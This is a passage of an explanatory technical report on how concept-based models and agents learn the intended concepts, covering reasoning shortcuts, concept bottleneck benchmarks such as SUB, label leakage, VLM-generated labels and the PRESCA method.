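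Engineers can check a task before training by counting the maps from true to predicted concepts that fit the training decisions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces countrss, a program that counts the fitting maps in which each predicted concept depends on one true concept. For three bits and the rule "all are on", with every combination in the data, it finds 6 maps, one for each ordering of the bits, because the rule treats the bits alike. For XOR of three bits, it finds 24 with every combination in the data and 192 with only one training example.

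Checking by hand for pairs of concepts that could be swapped can miss mix-ups that involve three or more concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives a counterexample in which no swap of two values satisfies the constraints but a longer cycle does. A traffic light that runs green, yellow, red and back to green illustrates this. If the only rule is that order, a system can call green "yellow", yellow "red" and red "green" without breaking the rule, but swapping only two of the names would break it.

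### How often trained networks take them

In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three model designs on the XOR of three bits, with every combination in the training data. They kept 30 models of each design that had nearly the best possible score, and all 90 had learned a shortcut. On sums of two handwritten digits, again with every pair in the training data, between 83% and 100% of models learned a shortcut, depending on the design. No model learned a shortcut on either task when the network processed each bit or digit separately.

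Separate processing was not enough when the data covered few combinations. In another test, the training data held only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Two of the designs had F1 scores above 0.98 on the sums but below 0.005 on the digits. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms.

Results on real driving images are less extreme. The first row below comes from the same 2023 work, in which DeepProbLog used 21 concepts to choose among driving actions. The other rows come from *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, in which Song and Hoehndorf (2026) compared several methods.

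| Task | Decision score without concept labels | Concept F1 without concept labels | Concept F1 with concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving images, 21 concepts | 0.71 (F1) | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Driving images, 6 concepts | 0.77 (accuracy) | 0.28–0.36 | 0.46 |
| Digit sums, all pairs in training | 0.99 (accuracy; 0.53 for one method) | 0.21–0.50 | 0.99 |
| Digit sums, four pairs in training | 1.00 (accuracy) | 0.27–0.40 | 0.70 |

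With all pairs in training, concept labels raise the digit score to 0.99, so nearly all of the shortfall is due to the missing labels. Missing labels explain much less of the shortfall on the six-concept driving task, where even full labels give a score of only 0.46. Song and Hoehndorf trained a small network on fixed image features for that task, and much of the low score is probably due to concepts the network could not recognise from those features. On both tasks, decision accuracy is a poor guide to how well the concepts were learned. Removing one term from their method's training objective lowered concept F1 on the driving task from 0.36 to 0.11 but left decision accuracy at 77%.

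Bortolotti and colleagues directly tested the change of rule on computer-generated street scenes in which a vehicle may cross red lights in an emergency. DeepProbLog's decision F1 fell from 0.80 under the ordinary rule to 0.62 under the new one. Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic, fell from 0.82 to 0.72. An ordinary network with no explicit rule fell the most, from 0.93 to 0.47. A classifier built on CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text, fell only from 0.90 to 0.81, although its concept score of 0.43 was the lowest of the five systems tested. The researchers had to infer the last two systems' concepts from their internal activity, which adds noise. Even so, a low concept score did not reliably predict a large drop.

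### Remedies and their costs

The driving example shows how much each kind of extra information could achieve. The counts assume that the system satisfies each added requirement perfectly.

| Added to correct ordinary decisions | Maps left | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | Any report that leads to "stop" |
| Concept labels for "pedestrian only" and "red light only" | 3 | The report when both are present |
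| Correct emergency decisions | 4 | The red-light report when a pedestrian is present |
| Reconstruction of the image | 6 | The three stop situations can trade names |
| Those concept labels and reconstruction | 1 | Nothing |
| Each concept's report depends on that concept alone | 1 | Nothing |

**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy. They solve the problem completely if they cover every combination of concepts, but 21 yes/no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations. Many of those are impossible on a real road, and the rest are still too many to label. Partial labels may not be enough. In the test with 16 digit pairs, concept F1 with partial labels alone was about 0.001 for DeepProbLog and 0.002 for Logic Tensor Networks. Adding a penalty that encouraged the models to use all the digits raised the scores to 0.88 and 0.99. A third design reached only 0.42 with both partial labels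 and the penalty. Labels from a large pre-trained model are cheaper, but they include that model's mistakes.

**Training on several tasks at once** can replace concept labels if the tasks share the same concepts. In the 2023 experiments, models that learned only sums, from a few digit pairs, had a concept F1 of about zero. Models that learned sums and products together reached at least 0.98 with all three designs. The second task must rule out the wrong readings that the first allows. Suppose the training pairs are 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, and the second task is to say whether the first digit is larger. A model that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6 still gets every answer right. For the car, emergency decisions are a better second task because they determine the pedestrian report in all four situations. Someone must still collect the correct decisions for the second task, and there is no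 general method for designing one that removes every shortcut.

**Changing the rule** needs no labels, but it does require another fact. Engineers could add that a light is never red and green at once. Then, in a frame with a pedestrian and a green light, an extractor that reports the green light correctly can't also report the pedestrian as a red light. But the added fact has to be true, and a single frame can show a red arrow beside a green light. A strict rule would exclude the true reading of that frame, so Song and Hoehndorf make such rules soft. A combination that breaks a rule stays possible, but its weight is multiplied by e^(−*βλ*), where *λ* is the weight of that rule and *β* sets the strength of all the rules.

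The soft rules raised concept F1 on digit sums to 0.50, compared with 0.21 to 0.27 for the other methods. Nearly all the gain came from one rule about the order of the two digits, which held because the researchers had built that order into the data. Without that rule, the score was 0.26. The method therefore depends on someone knowing the fact that the decisions leave open. When the researchers deliberately added a rule that favoured a shortcut, the system's reading of the digits moved towards the shortcut as the rule's weight increased. Some rules also can't be added to. For example, editing the rule for a sum would change what a sum is.

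**Reconstruction** adds a second network that must rebuild the image from the concept values and a record of style, such as handwriting. Situations that look different must then get different reports, so the model can't report "red light" for every reason to stop. It can still swap two concepts consistently, because the second network can learn to draw a pedestrian whenever the reported concept is "red light". Rebuilding a real street scene is also hard, and may require outlines of the objects in it. In the test with 16 digit pairs, concept F1 with reconstruction alone was 0.001 or below for every design.

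**Prototypes** need very few labels. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025), a network maps each image to a point in an abstract space, and a concept's prototype is the average of the points for its labelled examples. The system classifies new images by their distance from each prototype. During training, the correction for an unlabelled image depends on how badly it breaks the rule and which prototypes it is near. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.96 on sums of even and odd digits, and from 0.25 to 0.94 on a task about patterns of coloured shapes.

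Their guarantee assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. This is nearly true of handwritten digits, but it is in doubt for rare states, because an image of a pedestrian lying in the road may be closer to the prototype for "no pedestrian". *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) adds the practical objection that engineers must design a new training objective by hand for each task.

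**Separate processing** removes all 26 shortcuts in the driving example if the pedestrian report depends only on the pedestrian and the light report only on the light. This takes little work for digits that sit side by side. In a street scene, the engineers first need a component that finds the pedestrian and the light in the image, which can make its own mistakes.

None of the remedies that researchers have tried on real driving images removed every shortcut, according to the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, and that includes concept labels and prototypes. (Other methods, such as BEARS, flag the affected concepts without repairing them.)

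### When the user labels the word directly

The manager who labels photographs "wet floor" or "not wet floor" is in a better position than the car company. Her labels give the value of the concept directly, so there is no intervening rule that could make two different values look the same. A classifier that matches her labels therefore cannot be using a reasoning shortcut in the states she has labelled. Marconato and colleagues distinguish reasoning shortcuts from the more familiar kind, in which a network relies on a misleading feature of the image. The sign rule is a shortcut of this familiar kind.

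The same kind of counting still helps her. Each scene can be described by whether it has water and whether it has a sign. Her photographs show only scenes with both or neither, so four classifiers fit: "water", "sign", "water and sign", and "water or sign". A photograph of an unsigned puddle rules out "sign" and "water and sign". She needs another photograph, of a sign on dry floor, to rule out "water or sign".

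Two of the theory's assumptions fit this problem less well. The identification result assumes that each image has one correct set of concept values, which is false for borderline cases such as the damp floor. The theory also assumes that the system and the user have the same list of concepts. Marconato and colleagues say that the case where the lists differ is unexplored.

The theory applies in full again once the agent learns from its decisions too. If the robot must go around both wet floor and carpet, and after the first 60 labels the manager only marks its routes as good or bad, those marks don't depend on whether the robot distinguishes the two. Further training could then blur the two concepts without reducing the robot's good marks. The overview describes a similar case from work by Umili and colleagues (2024), in which a game-playing agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem before reaching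 a door. The two objects play the same role in the reward, so the agent can swap their names and still play perfectly. The swap matters only when the agent gets a new task that requires one particular object.

Concept bottleneck models that learn the final rule as well as the concepts have even more ways to fit the training data. Suppose a model is trained to classify the sum of two digits as odd (1) or even (0), and no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can learn to label each digit as odd (1) or even (0) and subtract the second label from the first. This gives the right answer on every training pair, but gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. Even when concept labels make the concepts accurate, the learned rule can still be wrong.

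## Image experiments with concept bottleneck models

A researcher can test which concept a network has learned by changing one feature of a picture and checking whether the right concept score changes. For the cleaning robot, the researcher would edit the sign out of a photograph of a familiar corridor and leave the water on the floor.

### Birds with one attribute replaced

Koh and colleagues tested their bird model on new photographs of the 200 species in its training data. A model could have done well on that test by identifying a blue jay and returning the standard list of blue jay attributes, even if it could not recognise a blue crown. Bader and colleagues built SUB, a set of 38,400 generated pictures, to distinguish recognising an attribute from inferring it from the species. Each picture shows a species with one attribute replaced, such as a cardinal with a needle-shaped beak. The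 species and the new attribute both occur in the training data, but not together.

Such pictures are hard to make because an image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to produce an ordinary blue jay. The generator starts from random noise and, guided by the text, predicts and removes some of it at each step. The researchers ran two generations in parallel from the same noise, one for the altered jay and one for "a bird with a yellow crown", which the generator draws easily. At first they averaged the two noise predictions across the whole image, so both pictures took on the same layout. Later they averaged only where the predictions were most alike, and finally not at all. The yellow crown carried over to the jay, and they discarded the picture of the other bird.

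They also had to make sure that the pictures showed what they were supposed to show:

- They kept only the 33 species that the generator drew reliably. A separate bird classifier had to identify all 20 test pictures of a species correctly.
- They kept 45 attributes that InternVL-2.5, a model that answers questions about images, could identify in real photographs at least 90% of the time.
- For each of the 1,485 combinations they generated 500 pictures, discarded those in which InternVL did not find the new attribute, and kept the 50 in which it was most confident. They dropped any combination that yielded fewer than 50.
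- Volunteers then checked 40 pictures per attribute. The researchers removed attributes that were clearly present in fewer than 90% of the pictures, along with combinations that had changed too much else.

This left 32 attributes and 768 combinations. In a second study, volunteers looked at three pictures of each combination and chose the attribute they saw from a list of alternatives, such as the possible crown colours. They chose the intended attribute 94.0% of the time.

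The standard bird models have scores for 17 of the 32 attributes. On those, a CBM with independent training detected the new attribute in 40.8% of pictures. Its accuracy on the same attributes in ordinary photographs of familiar species was 95.9%.

### Two ways to be wrong

When a yellow crown replaces a blue one, the model may miss the yellow crown or still report a blue one. SUB has a score for each error, and the "average" column in the table is the mean of the two. "Graded" labels record how confident the annotators were, instead of a plain yes or no.

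| Model | Training labels | New attribute detected | Removed attribute correctly absent | Average | Familiar birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | One list per species | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46% | 95.9% |
| Joint CBM | One list per species | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44% | 96.1% |
| Separate network for each concept | One list per species | 0.4% | 100.0% | 50% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | One list per species | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66% | 77.9% |
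| Independent CBM | One list per species, graded | 12.9% | 94.0% | 53% | 84.8% |
| Independent CBM | One list per photograph | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53% | 81.6% |
| Independent CBM | One list per photograph, graded | 11.2% | 91.6% | 51% | 80.9% |
| People | – | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95% | 79.4% |

Neither SUB score is very informative alone, because a model that always answered "absent" would score 0% on new attributes and 100% on removed ones. The design with a separate network for each concept comes very close to this. Its perfect score on removed attributes is therefore not evidence that it detected the change. Its 78.3% on familiar birds is probably about what a model that always answered "absent" would score, since most attributes are absent from most birds. Training on graded labels also shifts answers toward "absent", but less strongly.

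The average corrects for this, because random guessing and always giving the same answer both score 50%. The independent CBM scores slightly below that. It predicted the removed attribute in 48.4% of pictures and the visible new one in only 40.8%. One would expect this if the model were partly identifying the species and filling in the rest from that.

The concept embedding model is the only one clearly above 50%, but it is still far below people. It represents each concept with two sets of numbers, one for its presence and one for its absence, whereas an ordinary CBM uses a single score. On familiar birds, it is no more accurate than the model that almost never returns "present".

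### Labels that belong to the species

People score lower than most of the models on familiar birds because the usual labels describe the species, not the individual photograph. Each species has one list of attributes, set by majority vote, and the human score of 79.4% is the rate at which one person's labels for one photograph match that list. Bader and colleagues found that when the list includes an attribute, the person who labelled the photograph marked it only 57.5% of the time. The agreement of about 82% that Saralajew and colleagues found covers all attributes, including the many that are absent.

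Species lists also let a network succeed by memorising. If every blue jay has the label "blue crown" and every cardinal does not, the label depends only on the species. A network that identifies the species and looks up its list will therefore match every training label, just as the sign rule matched all of the manager's photographs. It will also match every label in an ordinary test set, which contains the same species. The network sees at most 200 combinations of attributes in the lists, and SUB consists of combinations outside that set.

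The table suggests that labelling each photograph separately helps only a little. False alarms for the removed attribute fell from 48% to 26%, but detection of the new attribute also fell, from 41% to 33%. The average rose from 46% to 53%. The labels for individual photographs are noisy, so this is not a fair test of careful labelling. Even with perfect labels, nearly every blue jay in the photographs would have a blue crown, so the species would still predict crown colour very well.

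### The limits of generated birds

Every picture in SUB has a replaced attribute, and there is no matching set of unaltered generated birds for comparison. The low scores could therefore partly reflect the look of generated pictures rather than the new combinations of attributes. The classifier used to select species recognised ordinary generated birds perfectly, so at least one network trained on photographs could classify generated pictures, but it was a different network from the ones tested on SUB and had a different task.

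The original species also wasn't always recognisable after the replacement. Volunteers recognised it in more than half of the pictures for 27 of the 33 species, and in more than 90% for only 10 of them. If an edited picture of a grebe no longer looks like a grebe, it is a poor test of whether a model has memorised grebes, although the model should still detect the new attribute. Only four volunteers checked the pictures, far fewer than labelled the original photographs.

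Part of the selection favoured the models, because the researchers kept the pictures in which another model detected the new attribute most clearly. The attribute may be harder to see on a real bird with unusual plumage. People scored 94%, so the attributes are unlikely to have been invisible. SUB is therefore good evidence that these models handle new combinations badly, but the 40.8% figure does not estimate how often they would fail on real unusual birds.

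### What the concept scores depend on

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, examined the bird models with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. They used training photographs for which the model had returned the right concept. Under both joint and independent training, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" did not pick out the leg. However, saliency maps are an indirect tool, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing versions were badly suited to these models.

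A more direct test is to cover part of the image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define a concept's *local region* as the smallest part of an image that is enough to determine the concept. For "tail colour", that is the tail. They blacked out each concept's local region and measured how much the concept's score changed on a scale from 0 to 1. They then measured the change when they blacked out an unrelated concept's region instead. In a sound model, the score should change a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

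| Images | Model | Change when the concept's own region is covered | Change when an unrelated region is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Ordinary CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Birds | Ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Everyday scenes | Ordinary CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

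In bird images, covering the tail affects the tail-colour score about as much as covering something else. The ordinary concept bottleneck model does much better on artificial shapes, where a triangle on the left doesn't help predict the shape on the right.

Raman and colleagues see some promise in newer designs, such as the probabilistic CBM, which represents its uncertainty about each concept. On everyday scenes, it shows a wider relative gap between the two kinds of masking. But on birds, its scores barely change whichever part is covered. If covering the tail doesn't affect a model's score for tail colour, the model is no better at detecting tail colour than one whose score changes equally whichever part is covered.

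Inferring the tail from the body is often sensible. A birdwatcher who sees only the front half of a cardinal will say that its tail is red and will nearly always be right. Raman and colleagues argue that a score inferred this way can no longer explain the model's decision, since "red tail" may just mean "red head". For an agent, the objection is more practical. A robot that infers water from a yellow sign is also making a sensible inference, but it will miss a puddle that has no sign.

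### Attributes that occur together

Models can make these inferences because real attributes occur together. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher studied this directly in 2023, using artificial birds. Bader and colleagues report that the study found CBMs had trouble classifying attributes when the concepts were highly correlated. The study also proposed training a separate network for each concept, so that clues to one attribute would not affect the prediction of another. That design detected 0.4% of SUB's new attributes. Separate networks can't share what they learn, but each still receives the whole photograph and can infer the species from it.

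The coloured digits in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) show why ordinary scores can hide the problem. The researchers varied how often a digit's colour matched its value, from never to always. As the match became more reliable, the models identified concepts and performed the final task more accurately, because they could infer the digit from its colour. That correlation raises accuracy on familiar images but misleads the model when a digit appears in the wrong colour.

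Raman and colleagues prove a bound on how well a model can do by such inference alone. Suppose it already recognises some concepts perfectly, and *s* facts about them serve as clues to another concept. Each clue is present in at least a share *β* of images, and when it is present it gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − *α*. Then there is a way to predict the other concept, without examining it at all, with

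error ≤ *α* + (1 − *β*)ˢ.

The first term covers clues that mislead, and the second covers images that contain no clue. With ten clues, each present in 30% of images and right 98% of the time, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 4.8%. A concept predictor could thus be more than 95% accurate and never use the part of the image that the word refers to. (The second term treats the clues as if they turned up independently. Bird attributes do not, so the true figure could be higher.)

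The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. Raman and colleagues tested trained models, varying how many of the available concept combinations the training data contained. They compared pairs of images in which a given concept had the same true value and recorded the largest difference between the model's two scores for it. The average difference fell on all three kinds of images as the training data became more varied. With half of the combinations, it was 0.06 on artificial shapes and 0.14 on birds and everyday scenes.

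Concept activation vectors, which represent a concept as a direction inside an already trained network, share this weakness with concept bottlenecks. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that correlated concepts can make explanations based on these vectors misleading. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) traces the trouble in CBMs to the assumption that concepts are independent, which it considers reasonable for plainly visible attributes such as colour but less so for concepts such as shape. Several groups have responded by arranging concepts in hierarchies or decision trees. This lets a model represent that two attributes usually occur together, which is useful for ordinary birds but does not teach it what to do when a bird has only one of them.

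### Changes made on purpose

Concept scores can depend on pixels that carry no information about the concept, so correlation cannot be the whole explanation. In the artificial images of Raman and colleagues, each position held a triangle or a square, chosen independently of the others. The models learned to identify every shape perfectly. The researchers then searched for the pixel changes outside a shape's region that would alter its score the most. The scores moved by at least 0.4 on average in every model, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Greater depth made the problem worse even when the researchers held the number of parameters fixed.

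An earlier paper, *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022), was the first systematic study of malicious attacks on CBMs. It introduced concept erasure attacks, which alter an image so that the model stops detecting a concept that is there, and concept introduction attacks, which make it detect one that isn't. The paper also proposed a defence, adversarial training, which trains the model on altered images, and reported that it worked. Raman and colleagues had less success with adversarial training. On their artificial images, scores still moved by 0.6 to 0.9. Their test was very demanding, because their search could change everything outside the concept's region without limit.

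Attacks are weak evidence of how often a robot will go wrong by accident, because real corridors don't contain pixels optimised to fool it. They matter more where someone has a motive to hide a concept from a system or to plant one. They also show that a network can perform perfectly on a task without misleading clues and still respond to parts of the image unrelated to the word.

### Whether pretrained models already know the words

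All of these networks learned their concepts from a few thousand labelled images, which may be an outdated way to teach a word. A vision-language model (VLM) has trained on a huge number of captioned pictures, in which blue crowns appear on many kinds of bird and puddles appear with and without signs, so it should have learned what "wet floor" means before the manager labels anything. The compression argument of Marty and colleagues supports this, because varied earlier training should make the right rule easier to learn.

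Bader and colleagues tested six such models on SUB. All were CLIP-type models, which turn an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measure how well the lists match. For each picture, the model had to choose one attribute from all those in a group, such as all the crown colours, or "none".

| Model | New attribute chosen | Removed attribute avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 9.3% | 90.7% |
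| CLIP, smaller version | 39.2% | 73.1% |
| CLIP, larger version | 45.5% | 73.2% |
| SigLIP, smaller version | 45.2% | 77.5% |
| SigLIP, larger version | 45.7% | 81.7% |
| SigLIP2, smaller version | 40.0% | 76.6% |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.8% | 77.6% |
| People | 92.4% | 97.3% |

These figures are similar to those for CBMs but indicate better performance, because choosing correctly from a long list is harder than answering yes or no. The best model chose correctly five times as often as chance, so broad training evidently helps. But all six models also chose the attribute that was no longer there two to three times as often as chance. For example, when the picture showed a blue jay with a yellow crown, the rest of the bird still biased the answer towards blue.

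The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The newest, SigLIP2, did worse than the SigLIP model of the same size, so progress within this family is not steady. No one appears to have published SUB scores for the large multimodal models that people now use, and those could be much higher. When SUB was being made, people usually agreed with InternVL-2.5 when it was most confident that a new attribute was present, and the labels were 98.9% correct after volunteers checked them. This suggests that a general question-answering model could recognise many of these combinations. The researchers discarded the pictures in which InternVL-2.5 did not find the attribute, so it is unknown how many it missed.

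### Pretrained models as a source of labels

Many systems use a VLM only during training, to label images in place of paid human annotators. A smaller CBM then learns from those labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compares labels from three models with expert annotations. Each cell below gives precision (the share of the labels that are right) and then recall (the share of true cases the model finds), averaged over concepts.

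| Labelling model | Rendered 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3, a small question-answering model | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The results are worst on the simplest pictures, which show rendered shapes and call for concepts such as "red object" and "blue wall". Debole and colleagues think it unlikely that the models lack the words for colours and shapes. They suspect that the computer-generated scenes are too unlike the training images. If so, a model can apply a word correctly to photographs but fail to do so on other kinds of pictures, which is the rare-state problem at a larger scale.

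The good results on birds call for caution because, if the expert labels are the usual species lists, a labelling model could match them from knowledge of the species without examining the individual photograph. SUB would better test whether the model uses the photograph.

The CBMs trained on these labels often gave good final answers anyway. On the rendered shapes, the task was to say whether a red pill-shaped object was present. A model trained on CLIP's scores reached an F1 of 0.96 on that question, close to the 0.99 of a CBM trained on expert labels. Yet its concept score was 0.31, against 0.99 for the expert-trained model. On celebrity faces, every model trained on VLM labels reached at least 0.95 on the final task, with concept scores between 0.32 and 0.51. The expert-trained model's concept score was 0.75. (The concept score is the area under the ROC curve, for which random guessing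 normally gives 0.5. Many of the reported values are well below that, so they are safer for comparing models than for judging any one of them.)

Debole and colleagues did not test larger VLMs, because labelling a whole data set with them costs much more. They accept that better models may close the gap. They recommend making CBMs more tolerant of bad labels and asking people to label the concepts on which the VLM is weakest.

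### Random directions that rival named concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) can give good final answers even when its concepts mean little. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies *post-hoc* CBMs, which add a concept layer to an already trained network. The network turns an image into a long list of numbers, called activations, and the concept layer converts these into concept scores for a final classifier.

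The researchers replaced the named concepts with meaningless ones, each a randomly weighted sum of the activations. As they added more of these random concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, approached that of the original network. Models with named concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random ones. The results were similar on a data set of birds and two others.

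The reason is simple algebra. Two different weighted sums of two unknown numbers are usually enough to work out both numbers. The activations of a real network have many entries but tend to vary in far fewer independent ways, say *m*. If they lie in a flat *m*-dimensional space, one can write them as *a* = *Uz*, where *z* holds *m* numbers and *U* is fixed. The random scores are then *c* = *PUz*, where *P* holds the random weights. With at least *m* scores, the equations can almost certainly be solved:

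*a* = *U*(*PU*)⁺*c*,

where (*PU*)⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the matrix that undoes *PU*. The final classifier can rebuild the original activations from the scores and then do what the network would have done without any concepts. (This is an extreme case of the leakage described earlier.)

High final accuracy therefore does not show whether "striped" means striped. To measure that separately, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of single objects that differ in shape, colour and texture, with 36 classes. They compared the usual final classifier, which learns to classify as well as it can from whatever scores it receives, with a fixed classifier that applies the correct rule to the concepts.

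| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Final accuracy, learned rule | Final accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, images of a very different kind | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another pretrained model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

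The learned rule has nearly perfect accuracy in every row, while the correct rule's accuracy ranges from 100% down to 4%, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. Grounding DINO's row also illustrates a lesson from SUB. The model rarely detected the concepts in these images, so its 85% probably comes largely from correct "absent" answers, which are not enough to identify a red striped square.

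### Labels from the wrong images, and errors with a pattern

The second row of the table is more worrying for anyone who plans to reuse a concept learned from other data. The labels were all correct, but the concept layer learned "striped" from abstract patterns, and what it learned did not transfer to small geometric objects. Post-hoc CBMs often learn concepts this way, from a general collection of labelled images, because the task's own images have no concept labels.

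Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate the risk by training another classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. If its error rate is *ε*, the distance between the sets is about

*d* = 2(1 − 2*ε*),

and the error on the task is at most the error on the borrowed images plus *d*/2, plus terms that they treat as small or constant. If the classifier can only guess, *ε* is 50% and the distance is zero. If it is always right, the bound adds 100 percentage points and guarantees nothing. In their experiments the distance correlated with the actual loss of concept accuracy at above 0.9 on the artificial images and above 0.85 on birds, though they compared only a few image collections. The method needs no concept labels from the new setting, which makes it cheap. It would probably catch the robot's move to the night shift, when 40% of frames show unsigned water. It would not catch the original fault,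 because unsigned puddles in 0.5% of frames hardly change the overall look of the data.

The third row shows that a CBM can survive a great deal of random error. The researchers explain this with the gradient, which gives the direction in which training would still move the concept layer if it had the correct labels. After training on imperfect labels, it is proportional to the average of

(supplied label − correct label) × activation.

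If the errors are unrelated to anything the network detects, this average is zero and the concept layer is already where correct labels would have put it. If a VLM labels every picture of water as containing a boat, the errors correlate with the network's response to water, and training builds them into the "boat" concept. All three pretrained models made this second kind of error on both the artificial images and images of real birds.

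On the artificial images, Grounding DINO's errors correlate least with the network's activations, at 0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Yet the correct rule was only 4% accurate when applied to Grounding DINO's concepts. Ranking labelling models by this correlation therefore requires considering the size of their errors too. Computing either measure requires correct concept labels for at least some of the images, and the VLM was supposed to make those labels unnecessary.

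## Experiments in teaching an agent a word with few labels

The bird networks learned from thousands of labelled photographs. Someone teaching a robot one new word will probably answer a few hundred questions at most, so which states the robot asks about matters a great deal.

### PRESCA, step by step

Soni and colleagues built PRESCA (Preference Specification through Concept Acquisition) for the Minecraft case mentioned earlier, in which the user wants to put the storage area off limits but the agent lacks the word. The agent moves on a seven-by-seven grid and must drop a ladder at a target. It can either pick up a plank and make a ladder at a crafting station, or enter the storage area, pick up a broken ladder and repair it at the station.

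Asking about random states would waste most of the user's answers, because the agent is seldom in the storage area. PRESCA avoids this by using a causal fact that the user supplies, which is that the agent can pick up the broken ladder only while it is in the storage area. In the simplest version of the experiment, the agent already has an accurate classifier for "has broken ladder". Training then goes as follows:

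1. The agent moves at random until "has broken ladder" changes from no to yes. It must have been in the storage area just before the change, so PRESCA records that earlier state as a positive example without asking anyone. It collects 40 of these.
2. Starting from one of the 40 states, the agent takes a short random walk, and PRESCA asks the user about the states along the way. This relies on an assumption called *concept locality*, that a concept which is true now will usually still be true a few actions later. The walks continue until PRESCA has 100 positive examples.
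3. PRESCA picks states at random from a long stretch of random exploration and asks about them until it has 200 negative examples. Here it relies on concept rarity, since a random state will usually be a negative.
4. A small neural network learns the concept from the labelled images.
5. The agent trains on its task with a new penalty. It loses 2 points whenever it visits a state that the classifier marks as "in storage area".

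The researchers set the other rewards to favor breaking the user's rule. The agent earns 1 point for delivering a ladder and 2 more for picking up the broken one, and it loses 0.0045 points for each step. Without the penalty, an agent following the best policy goes through the storage area every time.

| Method | Concept known at the start | Questions answered | Boxes drawn | Maps with the task completed | Maps with the storage area avoided |
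|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRESCA | Has broken ladder | 303 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| PRESCA | Has ladder | 381 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| PRESCA | Ladder at target | 382 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| PRESCA without boxes | Has ladder | 527 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| PRESCA without boxes | Ladder at target | 689 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Agent without the penalty | – | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the second and third rows, the agent knows only a later consequence of having been in the storage area, so PRESCA must first learn the concepts in between. To ask fewer questions, it has the user draw a box around the part of the image that shows an intermediate concept, for 15 images per concept. It then searches a large pool of images for similar patches. The closest matches become positive examples, and the least similar 75% of the pool become negative ones. Some of these automatic labels are wrong. Soni and colleagues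 accept these errors for the intermediate concepts, which only have to lead PRESCA to promising states, but they don't use such labels for "in storage area" itself.

The researchers collected 303 labels mostly because they had decided in advance to gather 100 positive and 200 negative examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether 50 labels would have been enough or whether a harder word would need 3,000.

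### What the ten maps leave open

The agent was trained and tested on the same ten maps. It used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every action in every state, so it couldn't apply what it learned to a new map. The classifier might have worked on a new map, but Soni and colleagues report how often the agent complied and don't give the classifier's accuracy.

Compliance is a weak test of the classifier. The broken ladder is worth 2 extra points, but to get it the agent must pass through at least two states in the storage area, one before picking it up and one after. If the classifier marks both, the agent loses 4 points and the trip isn't worth making. The classifier could miss all the other squares in the storage area, and the mistake would show up only if the agent's best remaining route crossed one of them. The perfect score is therefore evidence that the classifier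 works close to the broken ladder, where all its first positive examples came from.

The two assumptions also make PRESCA less likely to ask about odd cases. Under the locality assumption, it looks for likely positives close to the examples it already has. This search may cover the whole storage area in a seven-by-seven grid, but in a real warehouse it could miss an annexe on another floor. Under the rarity assumption, PRESCA looks for negatives by sampling states at random. By the missed-region formula, a sample of 200 states has a 37% chance of missing a region that makes up 0.5% of the states it is drawn from. A region that random exploration never enters can't appear in the sample.

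The questions were also easy for the simulated user, which answers all of them correctly, because the agent is always in exactly one square of the grid. A person might hesitate over whether a robot halfway through the storage-room door is in the room.

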